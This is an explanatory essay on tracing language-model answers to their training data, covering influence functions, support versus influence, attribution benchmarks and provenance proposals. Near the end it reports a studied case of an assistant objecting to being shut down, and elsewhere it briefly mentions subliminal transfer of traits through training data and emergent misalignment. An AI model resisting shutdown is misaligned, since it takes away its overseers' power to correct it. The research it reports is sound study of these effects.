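# Tracing a language model's answers to their training sources: influence, reliability and bias

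## The problem of tracing an answer to its training sources

A language model is a computer program that is trained on billions of documents and writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Tracing an answer to its training sources means working out which of those documents, or which websites, authors or datasets, the answer is based on. The news article *State Media Influences LLM Responses* reports that models typically cite no sources for what they learned in training, so users don't know where the information came from.

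Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether magnesium tablets stop leg cramps at night. Without searching the web, the chatbot replies that they do, and that most people notice a difference within two weeks. Suppose its training text included medical journal articles that mostly reported little benefit, patient forum posts that were mixed, and enthusiastic product pages from companies that sell magnesium. The person can't tell from the reply which of these sources influenced it most.

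*Large language models and misinformation* (2026), an editorial in The Lancet, says that models trained on incorrect health information are prone to false output, and that this risk is harder to deal with when developers do not disclose their training data.

### How training loses track of its sources

Before training, software cuts every document into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one such as "hypomagnesaemia" breaks into several. The model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the document, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in the same context.

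For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

the sum running over all the positions t in the document. Each document k yields a direction of change g_k for the weights, and the program takes a small step of size η along it. In the simplest version of the procedure, the weights after N documents are

w_N = w₀ + η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N).

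Real training handles many documents at a time and uses a more elaborate rule, but the difficulty already arises with the simple one. The finished model contains only the total, and you can't work out the individual contributions from it, just as you can't work out the deposits from a bank balance. The program also computes each g_k at the weights left by all the earlier documents, so a journal article's contribution depends on what the model processed before it. A developer may keep a log of which documents went in and when, and could use it to confirm that a seller's product page was in the training text, but not to determine how much that page affected the answer about cramps.

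Training text also tends to lack a label identifying its source. A page's web address, for example, is not part of the text that a model learns to predict unless a developer deliberately keeps it. The text still contains clues to its origin, because sellers, patients and researchers write differently. A phrase like "free delivery on two bottles" makes some continuations more likely than others. Using such clues improves a model's predictions, so training encourages it. A model can therefore learn to associate certain claims with certain kinds of page without storing a list of the pages.

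This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. It will probably continue the opening of a journal abstract about magnesium in cautious, academic language, and the top of a product page in sales language. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example conversations and on ratings of its replies. The assistant answers in a fairly uniform style, which removes some of the cues, such as sales patter and forum slang, that might have helped a reader of the base model's text guess what sort of source was behind it.

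Asking the assistant where it read something does not solve the problem. It will often name a source, but it predicts that name as it does any other text, and nothing in the training described so far checks the name against the documents that changed its weights.

### Why a link is not an answer

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. The answer about cramps came from this knowledge. Many chatbots can also use retrieval, in which software turns the question into a search, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input before the model writes its reply. Retrieval leaves a record, so the operator knows which pages the software fetched and can show links to them.

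Links to web pages don't reliably show where an answer came from. If the chatbot had run a search and linked to a hospital's advice page, most readers would take the hospital to be the source. But a system can compose a reply from parametric knowledge and look for a suitable page afterwards, in which case the link shows only that a page on the subject exists. Even when the system retrieves the page first, its weights still affect what it writes. Xie and colleagues (2024), cited in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), found that when supplied passages conflict, models prefer the ones that agree with their parametric knowledge. A model whose weights lean towards the sellers' view of magnesium might therefore favour the more enthusiastic of two retrieved pages. The link would be genuine, but the model would have chosen that page because of its training data.

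The links may not even be good evidence about the model. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of how AI models handle questions about Iran in Persian, replaces earlier reports from the same publisher because Gazzetta found that, for some models, its tests had measured a third-party search index, not the model's own retrieval. After rebuilding the study, it concluded that the search layer explained much of what it had previously attributed to the models' personality. Anyone who infers a model's training data from the websites it links to risks making the same mistake.

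There are good methods for checking whether the pages a model cites back its claims. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) describes one called SourceCheckup. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, writes a question based on a medical reference text, and the model under test answers it and supplies web addresses as sources. The software splits the answer into single medical statements and downloads the pages. Another model then judges whether the page backs each statement and gives a reason. This tests support, meaning whether a document's content backs a claim. A chatbot could take its view of magnesium entirely from product pages, cite a hospital page that happens to agree, and pass, so the test doesn't show where an answer came from. Support may well be more useful to know for a patient deciding whether to buy the tablets.

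### What the proposal asks for

Under the proposed remedy, developers would estimate which training sources are behind an answer, rate those sources for reliability and political alignment, and show readers both the estimates and the ratings. A provenance-aware model represents or reports which sources its outputs draw on and how those sources differ.

The first step is to estimate which training documents influenced an answer, because those are the documents to be rated for reliability and bias. This step is also the most technical, and it requires deciding what "source" means, since a document that changed the answer may not support it.

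The case for rating sources rests on the fact that some readers cannot check a claim themselves. Someone with leg cramps, for example, will not run a trial to test a treatment. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on the norms that should govern how models treat sources, defends attention to the speaker because, where nobody can verify a claim directly, the speaker's identity, their position and what they stand to lose by saying it are real evidence. A bare list of names would not give most people that evidence. They would need to know that a site which looks like a health magazine belongs to a supplement company, and few readers will look up who owns it.

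Reliability and political alignment need separate ratings. Reliability is how often a source's claims on a given subject are true. A source is politically aligned if its selection or framing of claims consistently favours one political side or government. A health ministry could be reliable on the dose of a vaccine but slanted on how well the government handled the epidemic, and a single score for trustworthiness would not show the difference. Political alignment is on the list because a model can inherit a slant that its developer never chose. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in their *Nature* paper on state media control and language models, stress that social and political institutions shape the information environment and, through it, the training data that exists to be collected.

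Whether removing the product pages from the training data would have changed the answer about cramps is a question of fact, even if it is hard to investigate, but a newspaper's neutrality depends partly on who is judging. This is a reason to report the estimated sources separately from the ratings, so that a reader who distrusts the ratings can still use the estimate.

Showing the results might be easy in the magnesium example. The reply could include a note that the answer appears to rest mainly on retailers' pages and forum posts, with little from clinical trials, and readers would immediately understand how far to trust it. But the note is useful only if the estimate behind it is sound, and a confident note based on a poor estimate would mislead people more than no note at all.

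### Where the idea came from

These demands arose at different times, and some early versions had a slightly different aim. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote an essay about getting capable models to do their best for people. One example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it seemed able to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. In practice it tended to continue the prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to practise closing the gap between what a model seemed able to do and what it did, including when the people giving it feedback knew less medicine than its training text contained.

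Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft that March. He wrote that GPT-3 has a great store of medical knowledge, but nobody knows where that knowledge is or how to make the model apply it instead of the other patterns it has stored. His larger fear was of far more powerful systems that would be just as opaque. He was asking for a map of the inside of the model rather than for its training sources, though the problem he described is also why people want those sources. Such a map might show which weights matter for a question about cramps without showing whether the content came from a journal or a shop.

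A commenter on the published essay described two extremes. GPT-3 might have something like a picture of medicine and a picture of the mistakes people make about it, and repeat the mistakes because it had learned to imitate people. Or it might have only a collection of things people say about medicine, with nothing to separate good advice from nonsense. In the first case, further training might bring out the medical knowledge. In the second, somebody would have to supply a filter for truth from outside, and the plan to draw out hidden medical knowledge would have little chance of working. The commenter guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

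Another participant doubted that GPT-3 had any general way of telling truth from noise, but expected it to pick up simple regularities. For example, the severity of a drug's side effects might depend on roughly fifteen facts about the patient, and a model could perhaps learn this relation from Reddit posts about medication even if medical science had not worked it out. The reply was that a model could contain useful statistics like these without ever using them to answer a question.

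That exchange didn't settle the matter, and GPT-3 is now a very old model, but the exchange does bear on what ratings could do. If the weights do contain both good advice and nonsense, information about who wrote what is an obvious candidate for the missing filter. However, the side-effects example counts against any simple rule of trusting journals over forums. A single post about a drug is weak evidence, but ten thousand of them may contain a pattern that no journal has published, and rating each source separately would miss it.

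Some suggestions in the same discussion are close to provenance schemes. One was to train the model on pieces of advice, each with a quality score, and then ask for advice with a high score. Another was to wrap training passages in written labels, such as one announcing correct medical advice, and later put the same label in the prompt. These labels describe quality or purpose, while a source tag names the document or dataset a text came from. Both work in much the same way, because the model learns which text goes with which label and then produces that kind of text when the label is in the prompt.

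An objection soon followed that users could also type the labels and cause problems. The proposer answered that developers could reserve a special code for authorised users, but conceded that attackers could probably find other inputs with the same effect. The objection was about security, not propaganda, but the later argument about targeted misinformation starts from the same possibility, since a label that makes a model draw on its best sources could in principle be used to make it draw on its worst.

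Another commenter suggested having the model look things up through internet searches that a human overseer could read, so that it relied less on knowledge stored in its weights. This would provide provenance through retrieval, but the origin of the answer about magnesium that the model draws from its weights would remain as obscure as before.

In a later proposal, the author asks for training sources specifically, arguing that language models should become more like Wikipedia and avoid resembling social media. Clear citation trails are among the academic virtues the author wants models to have. The author acknowledges that chatbots can already search the web and cite what they find, but thinks it would be better still if they could point to the relevant parts of the training data, to give some idea of how a response came about. The author adds that this might be too hard, and not important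 enough.

Knowing an answer's training sources matters more when the answer is slow or impossible to check. A reader who can look up a good review of the magnesium trials has little need to know where the chatbot's answer came from. Training sources also matter to anyone responsible for the model as a whole. If a developer traced a large share of its model's health answers to sellers' pages, it would learn something about its training data that checking claims one at a time might never reveal.

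The Wikipedia proposal also suggests an easier method, which doesn't require tracing any documents. Base models are very good statistical models of human writing, so an interface could report what types of people would give each answer to a question, and in what percentages. For cramps, it might break the answers down by pharmacists, forum users and retailers. This would describe plausible sources, meaning the kinds of writer likely to produce such a text, whether or not they did. The percentages would be the model's estimates and might not match a survey of real pharmacists.

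The most detailed plan is Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which describes five possible technologies for helping people work out what to trust. One of them, provenance tracing, would let readers trace a claim in a news article, research paper or chatbot's reply through its chain of citations to the original data. They would also see the assumptions made along the way and a reliability score for each link. Software would break documents into single claims and tag each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would follow explicit citations and infer missing ones, with a probability for each. Then it would compute the reliability scores from the quality of the sources at each level, and check for circular citations and conflicts of interest.

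Another sketch, reliability tracking, would rate people and organisations. It would collect an actor's public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then score whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the actor kept the promises. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. It is less sure how to handle controversial subjects, but suggests letting users choose the sources they trust or marking the subject as disputed.

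Nearly all of this concerns the citation history of public claims, not the training sources of an answer. Suppose a seller's page says that magnesium stops cramps and cites a blog, which cites a small trial in pregnant women. Forethought's system would show how far the claim differs from what the trial found, and that finding would hold whichever chatbot or person repeated the claim. An answer's training sources, however, depend on which model gave it. Two chatbots could give the same sentence about magnesium, one mostly because of journal articles and the other mostly because of sellers' pages, and the sentence's citation history would be the same for both.

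Forethought touches on the harder task of tracing an AI system's output back to its sources. It notes that this may depend on the system's architecture, with retrieval making it easy, and on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. Where tracing fails, it suggests that people place little trust in AI outputs that give no sources, which might push developers to build systems that outsiders can audit. Under that rule, people would place little trust in the reply about magnesium, and just as little in a reply based on the best trials until its developer found a way to show that basis.

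## What it means for a source to have shaped an output

The statement that the reply about magnesium came from a retailer's page could mean that the reply would have been different without the page (influence), that the page backs the reply (support), that the two share a sentence (textual match), or that the reply is the kind of thing retailers write (plausible source). It can be true in one of these senses and false in the others, so a developer who wanted to show the basis of the reply would first have to decide which sense to use.

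Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that two fields have used "attribution" differently. People who built citation tools meant finding a document that confirms an output, while people who studied training data meant finding a document that helped to produce it. The paper puts both into one framework with a scoring function v(z, s), which returns a number for how far s counts as a source of z, a piece of an output. Most of the disagreement is then about which function to use.

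### Four relations

Influence is how much an output would change if a developer removed a training source, added it or gave it a different weight. For removal, write D for the training data, x for the question, y for the answer, and p_D(y | x) for the probability that a model trained on D gives that answer. The influence of a source s is

I(s) = E[log p_D(y | x)] − E[log p_{D∖s}(y | x)],

where D∖s is the training data without s. The E stands for an average over many training runs, because two runs on the same data come out slightly different by chance. In this sense, "this answer came from X" is true if I(X) is clearly above zero. It is false if a model trained without X would have given the answer just as readily. You can't find this out by reading X, since it is a fact about a second model that usually nobody has trained. Researchers therefore estimate it, for example with influence functions.

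A similar test works for retrieval and takes much less compute, because it only requires deleting the fetched page from the model's input and asking again. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats tracing to such external documents as a separate problem from tracing to training data.

The formula concerns the exact wording of the answer, but often the meaning matters more. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If a model retrained without some source answers "3,475,000 meters", the source made no difference to the claim. If it answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute, because the answer no longer includes the exact figure. Worledge and colleagues recommended comparing meanings in this way but knew of no method that did so for language models, since existing methods measured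 changes in probability.

Support is a relation between two texts and doesn't depend on the model. "This answer came from X" is true in this sense if the answer's claim restates something in X or follows from it. X doesn't have to be correct or in the training data. An advertisement claiming that magnesium stops cramps fully supports a chatbot's claim that it does.

In the textual-match sense, a source shaped an answer if some passage appears word for word in both. The passage needs a minimum length, because a phrase like "talk to your doctor before taking" is on a vast number of pages. Anyone with the training text can check for a match by searching it, as the tool OLMoTrace does for models whose training text is public. Worledge and colleagues count exact match as a kind of support, but a matching page can contradict the answer. For example, a chatbot's sentence "magnesium stops leg cramps"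 may match a page about medical myths that quotes the claim in order to deny it.

X is a plausible source of a text if X is more likely than the other candidates to have written it, but not if another candidate is much more likely. This holds whether or not the model trained on anything by X.

### Hard cases

Suppose 1,000 web pages give the same wrong dose of magnesium, ten times too high, and a chatbot repeats it. Retraining the model without one of the pages would almost certainly leave the answer the same, because the other 999 would remain. Retraining it without any of them would probably change the answer. The answer therefore came from the pages together rather than from any single one, and a tool that scored pages one at a time could fail to identify any source for the error.

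A University of Waterloo lecture illustrates this puzzle with just two inputs, using y = x₁ or x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Changing either input alone leaves y at 1, which suggests that neither matters. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Whichever comes first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. By the same rule, each of 1,000 interchangeable pages would get a thousandth.

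A model can learn a text better when its training data contains near-copies of it, even though each copy then has less influence on its own. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random subset of about half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. They compared the versions trained with and without a record to measure how much it helped the model predict the record's text. The average was 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for records with four near-duplicates, which differed by a single token. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers far more closely, scoring 0.363 on a measure of overlap, against 0.070 for unique records.

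A single document's influence may not be exactly zero. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that leaving out one example very slightly shifted the output of a small network trained on data about concrete. Measuring that shift took a very large number of training runs, which would be impractical for a large language model. Adding up documents' separate influence scores can exaggerate their combined influence. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential alone, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one.

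A different problem arises when an answer combines two documents. Suppose a leaflet lists magnesium among the ingredients of a bedtime supplement, and a pharmacology page explains that magnesium stops the body absorbing a certain antibiotic properly. A chatbot warns someone not to take the supplement with the antibiotic. The documents support the warning only together, so software that checks one document at a time would find no support. If the model did combine the two, removing either from the training data would remove the warning. Scoring each document by the effect of its removal would then credit each with the whole warning, and the scores would add up to twice the effect.

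When an answer depends on combining premises from two documents, the Shapley value assigns each document one half, the same share it assigns to each of two copies. But deleting either document is enough to correct an error that depends on both premises, whereas an error supported by two copies persists until both are deleted.

It's uncertain how often models combine documents like this. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned invented facts from separate documents and completely failed to combine two of them when they had to answer immediately. They had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and none reliably beat guessing on a very simple question of this type. The leading commercial models are more capable,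 so these results may not apply to them. When models write out their reasoning, each step is a separate claim that a single document may support.

Inference from a large number of documents is better established. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models combined indirect evidence from many training documents to infer facts that none of the documents stated. A search for a single document behind such an answer would probably fail, and only the influence of the whole group would be informative.

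A model can learn style from a document without learning any facts from it. For example, a model might pick up a reassuring tone from hay fever leaflets that never mention magnesium. Without the leaflets, it would still recommend magnesium tablets, but in a drier tone. Because the leaflets influenced the wording but not the claim, a note naming them as the source of the medical advice would be misleading. Searching for shared text won't reliably find such documents. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, observe that string matching may trace some facts but not the stylistic features of creative writing.

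However, style and fact are not always easy to separate. The original reply also included a promise that most people notice a difference within two weeks. If that is a stock phrase from the hay fever leaflets, the model produced a medical claim by imitating their style.

Training data can pass on a trait that has no visible connection to its content. In experiments on subliminal learning, researchers tell a model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers, then train a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes acquires the liking for cats, according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), though the data never mentions them. That paper disputes how general the effect is, linking it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that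 even if someone traced the behaviour to the right data, the relation between the two would not be clear.

Finally, suppose a developer trains a model on a synthetic page, written by another language model, that restates an old trial report. The report is not in the training data, so by the formula above the page has influence and the report has none, although both support the answer. If the page paraphrases the report and the chatbot paraphrases the page, the answer's text matches neither. An estimate of the plausible source may well point to a medical journal, because the vocabulary has survived. In this case, the estimate gets closer to the origin of the claim than influence does. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, warn that training on text from other models adds a second layer of unknown sources. If the report were in the training data too, the two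 documents would behave like the copied pages, and a reader should not count them as two pieces of evidence.

### Calculating a plausible source

Bayes' rule shows how to estimate a plausible source:

P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source).

P(source) is the prior, the probability you give each kind of source before looking at the text. P(text | source) is the likelihood, the probability of the text if that kind of source had written it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so you multiply the two numbers for each candidate, then divide each product by their total to make the results add up to 1.

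Suppose the text is a cautious sentence about magnesium that gives a confidence interval. The candidate sources are forums, news sites and journals, with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A news site is twice as likely as a forum to produce such a sentence, and a journal is thirty times as likely as a forum.

| Candidate | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
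| News | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Journals | 0.05 | 30 | 1.50 | 0.56 |

The products add up to 2.70, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after taking the text into account. Journals have the highest posterior despite their small prior because they are much more likely than the other sources to contain such a sentence. The result depends heavily on the likelihoods, which are hard to know. If journals were only five times as likely as forums to contain the sentence, their posterior would drop to 0.17 and forums would have the highest, at 0.48.

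This calculation doesn't take into account what the model trained on. If the developer had left out every journal, the model could still have learned to write such sentences from news reports and textbooks that quote journals, and the calculation would still give journals 0.56. A developer who knows what is in the training data could set the prior for journals to zero, but outsiders usually can't. Even with the right priors, the result only shows who tends to write such text, and other documents may have changed this model's weights.

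Because the list of candidates leaves out retailers, they get no probability even if the text is a sales pitch. Post-training can also lead an assistant to restate a forum rumour in the tone of a hospital leaflet, which makes a hospital look like the plausible source. It would probably be better to base the likelihoods on the claim than on the wording. For example, a promise of improvement within two weeks is unlikely to come from a journal, even if the chatbot words it soberly.

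Researchers without access to a model's training data sometimes have to use similar data instead. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies models that misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The models' training data was not public, so the researchers searched an open collection for documents that strongly activated the internal features linked to the misbehaviour. They could not tell whether the models had trained on those documents, and they describe their method as identifying the kind of content that may have shaped the features. They did not have the computing budget to test the causal claim by adding or filtering such documents during training.

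### Evidence that the relations come apart

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced the first quantitative test of whether attribution methods can trace facts, which is still in use. They fine-tuned Google's mT5 model on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they contain. For facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, they used various methods to rank the training sentences as possible sources. They compared these methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model and ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight.

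The researchers scored each method by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first correct sentence, so a perfect score is 1. BM25 got 0.78. The best attribution method, which combined two others, got 0.68, even though the researchers had tuned the attribution methods extensively and had not tuned BM25. *DATE-LM* (2025) adapted the same material for newer models, and BM25 again did best. It put 78 to 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while no other method in the comparison exceeded 45%.

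The 2022 test measured support, since its correct sentences were those that express the fact, so it does not show that keyword search is better at finding causes. The researchers inferred influence because the model had only just learned the answer, and they acknowledged gaps in this reasoning. A model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence placing his birth in Honolulu, which the labels would mostly miss. It might also have partly learned a fact in earlier training. To avoid both problems, they made a second test from invented facts about numbered entities, varying the names so that keywords would match less often. On that test the order reversed, and the method based on the model's gradients (the directions in which training moves its weights) scored a perfect 1.00, while BM25 scored 0.88.

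A later paper, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), measured support and influence separately. It searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. To measure support, it used another model to judge whether a passage backed the fact. To measure influence, it gave the trained model one more step of training on a passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. BM25 was much better at finding support than the paper's influence method, TrackStar, scoring 0.69 against 0.34. But TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for BM25's.

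Many influential passages didn't state the fact in the model's answer. When the model gave a Dutch writer's native language as Dutch, the top passage reported that he was born in Amsterdam. When it correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have been guessing from the name. Neither passage could serve as a citation, though both may help explain the answers. Chang and colleagues also found that the passages that influenced an answer and those that supported it matched more closely as models grew and trained on more text, though they still differed in the largest model.

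One measure of a passage's influence is how much a finished model changes when it is trained on that passage again. A passage that taught the model a fact earlier in training may add little the second time, so a low score doesn't prove that the passage was unnecessary.

The attribution methods also cause some of the apparent gap between support and influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts that it could only have learned from documents they wrote. The documents that supported an answer should therefore largely have been the ones that influenced it, yet most attribution methods still did badly. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that the TRAK method found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced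 it almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the documents contained distinctive words. Changing how the methods computed their scores recovered much of the lost performance.

Yu and colleagues then returned to the 2022 material, deleted the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 30% when they ranked documents with the best existing method and by 46% when they used the improved version, so the older method had been missing documents that mattered. The Amsterdam passage shows that a document can be influential without stating the fact, but the 2022 scores can't show how often that happens, because they mix a real difference between the relations with errors in measuring one of those relations.

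### Which relation each purpose needs

Someone checking a fact needs a reliable document that supports it. The document can come from anywhere, and one published after the model's training may be the best choice. Worledge and colleagues note that a single supporting source is enough if the collection is trustworthy, up to date and free of contradictions. Influence concerns why the chatbot made the claim, not whether the claim is true.

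To find the cause of an error, a developer has to measure influence, and to measure it over groups of documents because of cases like the 1,000 pages. Support helps narrow the search. Worledge and colleagues warn that influence methods can flag documents unrelated to the content of an answer, and that removing these documents may not change the answer's meaning. A developer investigating the wrong dose would therefore look for influential pages that also state that dose. This won't catch every error. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model got wrong, and found an influential passage supporting the model's answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were correct alternatives, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais when the expected answer was "comedian". More often the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing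 from partial information.

Bias is also a question of influence, but across many answers and whole websites or publishers. A politically aligned source can slant its coverage by choosing which true things to report, so every sentence a model learned from it might pass a test of support. A developer needs to know whether answers on a subject would lean differently without that source, or with less of it. Outsiders who can't retrain the model may have to start with plausible sources, those whose coverage the answers resemble, but a resemblance only gives them a hypothesis to test.

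Credit is harder, because it also depends on what people think authors deserve. An author who alleges copying needs a textual match. To show that the model memorised the passage, Worledge and colleagues would also require influence, since the same words might have reached the model from somewhere else. A scheme that pays authors for their contribution needs both influence and a rule for dividing it. If payment were based on the effect of removing one work at a time, authors whose works are interchangeable would get nothing. Under the Shapley value they would get equal shares, and all the shares would add up to the whole. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* cites both properties as advantages. Cherian's *Data Attribution* puts such game-theoretic methods in a separate category from predictive ones such as influence functions.

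Wührl and colleagues would have creators, users and the companies between them negotiate the rule, because their interests differ from one field to the next. Some statements, such as "grass is green", need no attribution. Under a rule that counted only influence within the training data, the researchers who wrote the old trial report would get nothing, because the model learned their result from the synthetic page. To pay them, someone would have to trace that page's own sources.

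## Estimating which documents influenced an output

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a document were removed from its training data. They work from the finished model, because retraining it once for each of billions of documents would take too much compute. They come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

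### The formula

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training document z, a number that is small when the model predicts the document well. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over N documents,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ).

The gradient ∇J is the list of slopes of J with respect to each weight. At the minimum θ*, every slope is zero, so ∇J(θ*) = 0.

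Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε. The quantity to minimise becomes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and its minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the slope is again zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

To find how fast the minimum moves, differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The first term becomes H · dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian of J, a square table of second derivatives showing how the slope for each weight changes as every other weight changes. The second term becomes ∇L(z, θ*). Therefore

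H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, which gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards a higher loss on document z, and giving z more weight in training moves the model's parameters the other way. H⁻¹ adjusts the size of the move. The parameters barely shift in directions where J curves steeply, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and they shift further where J is nearly flat.

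The last step is to choose something to explain, f(θ), such as the log probability of the chatbot's answer about cramps. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

with everything calculated at θ*. The ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side, so that the product is a single number. If it is positive, extra weight on the document makes the answer more likely. Adding one new document corresponds to ε = 1/N and removing an existing one to ε = −1/N, so you multiply the rate by that amount to estimate the change.

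You can check the formula by hand on a model whose single weight, θ, estimates the mean of 99 numbers. The loss on each number z is ½(z − θ)², so the average loss is lowest when θ equals the mean, which we take to be 10. If we add a data point at 60, the gradient of its loss at θ = 10 is θ − z = −50, and H is 1. By the formula, θ moves at a rate of 50, and multiplying by 1/99 gives an estimated shift of 0.505. The true new mean is (990 + 60)/100 = 10.5, a shift of 0.500.

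The prediction is slightly off because the formula gives a straight line, while the true shift, 50ε/(1 + ε), follows a curve. The error grows as more data changes. If you add 50 copies of the point at 60, the formula predicts a shift of 25.3, but the mean moves by only 16.8. An estimate that works for one web page may therefore work badly for a whole website.

### What fails in a large network

The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point. But in a large network, many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. H may then have no inverse, or J may curve downwards in some directions, and in either case the formula is meaningless.

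Researchers get around this by replacing H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to H that never curves downwards, and λI adds a small positive amount to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation work, but Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the result approximates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model to fit the document better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to where they are. This differs from training without the document from the start. They checked their estimates against models nudged in this way, but left open how well the nudge represents real training.

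H is also far too large to compute, with 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Even one document's gradient for such a model takes up 16 gigabytes (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*).

Finally, the formula doesn't account for the order of training. It uses only the final weights, though each document's effect depends on what came before it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this is why passages stating a fact were less prominent among their top-ranked results when the fact was extremely common. The model may learn early on that Munich is in Germany, after which passages stating this fact produce only tiny gradients.

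### Making the calculation affordable

The 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, was the first to apply influence functions to large language models. Its biggest model had 52 billion parameters, while earlier work had stopped at about 300 million. Instead of computing H, the researchers used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so H splits into one block per layer. It then builds each block from two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its output, and corrects the result using the measured size of the gradients. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, EK-FAC stores about 300 million numbers instead of 10 quadrillion.

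They also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and kept the layers that process each token separately. Earlier research had located factual knowledge in those layers. Leaving out attention probably reduces accuracy moderately. In a test on a very small model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that the same omission lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

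Even once H has been dealt with, estimating influence requires computing a gradient for every training document. For a full training set this costs about as much as the original training, which already ran to millions of dollars in 2023, and the simplest procedure repeats it for every question. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first used a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages, which biases the results towards passages that share words with the question. The second compressed the gradients of many questions so that they could share one pass through the training text. With this second method they scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the text.

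In one of the answers studied, an assistant objected to being shut down. For the model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but otherwise had little to do with it. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Larger models generally drew on passages related by theme, which a search for shared words would miss.

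The estimates were also sensitive to word order. A passage had a strong influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. If that holds for health advice, a page saying "for leg cramps, try magnesium" would influence an answer about cramps much more than one saying "magnesium helps with leg cramps".

The researchers analysed models that had not yet been post-trained and were smaller than the assistant that gave the answers. They therefore say their results show which passages put a response into a model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

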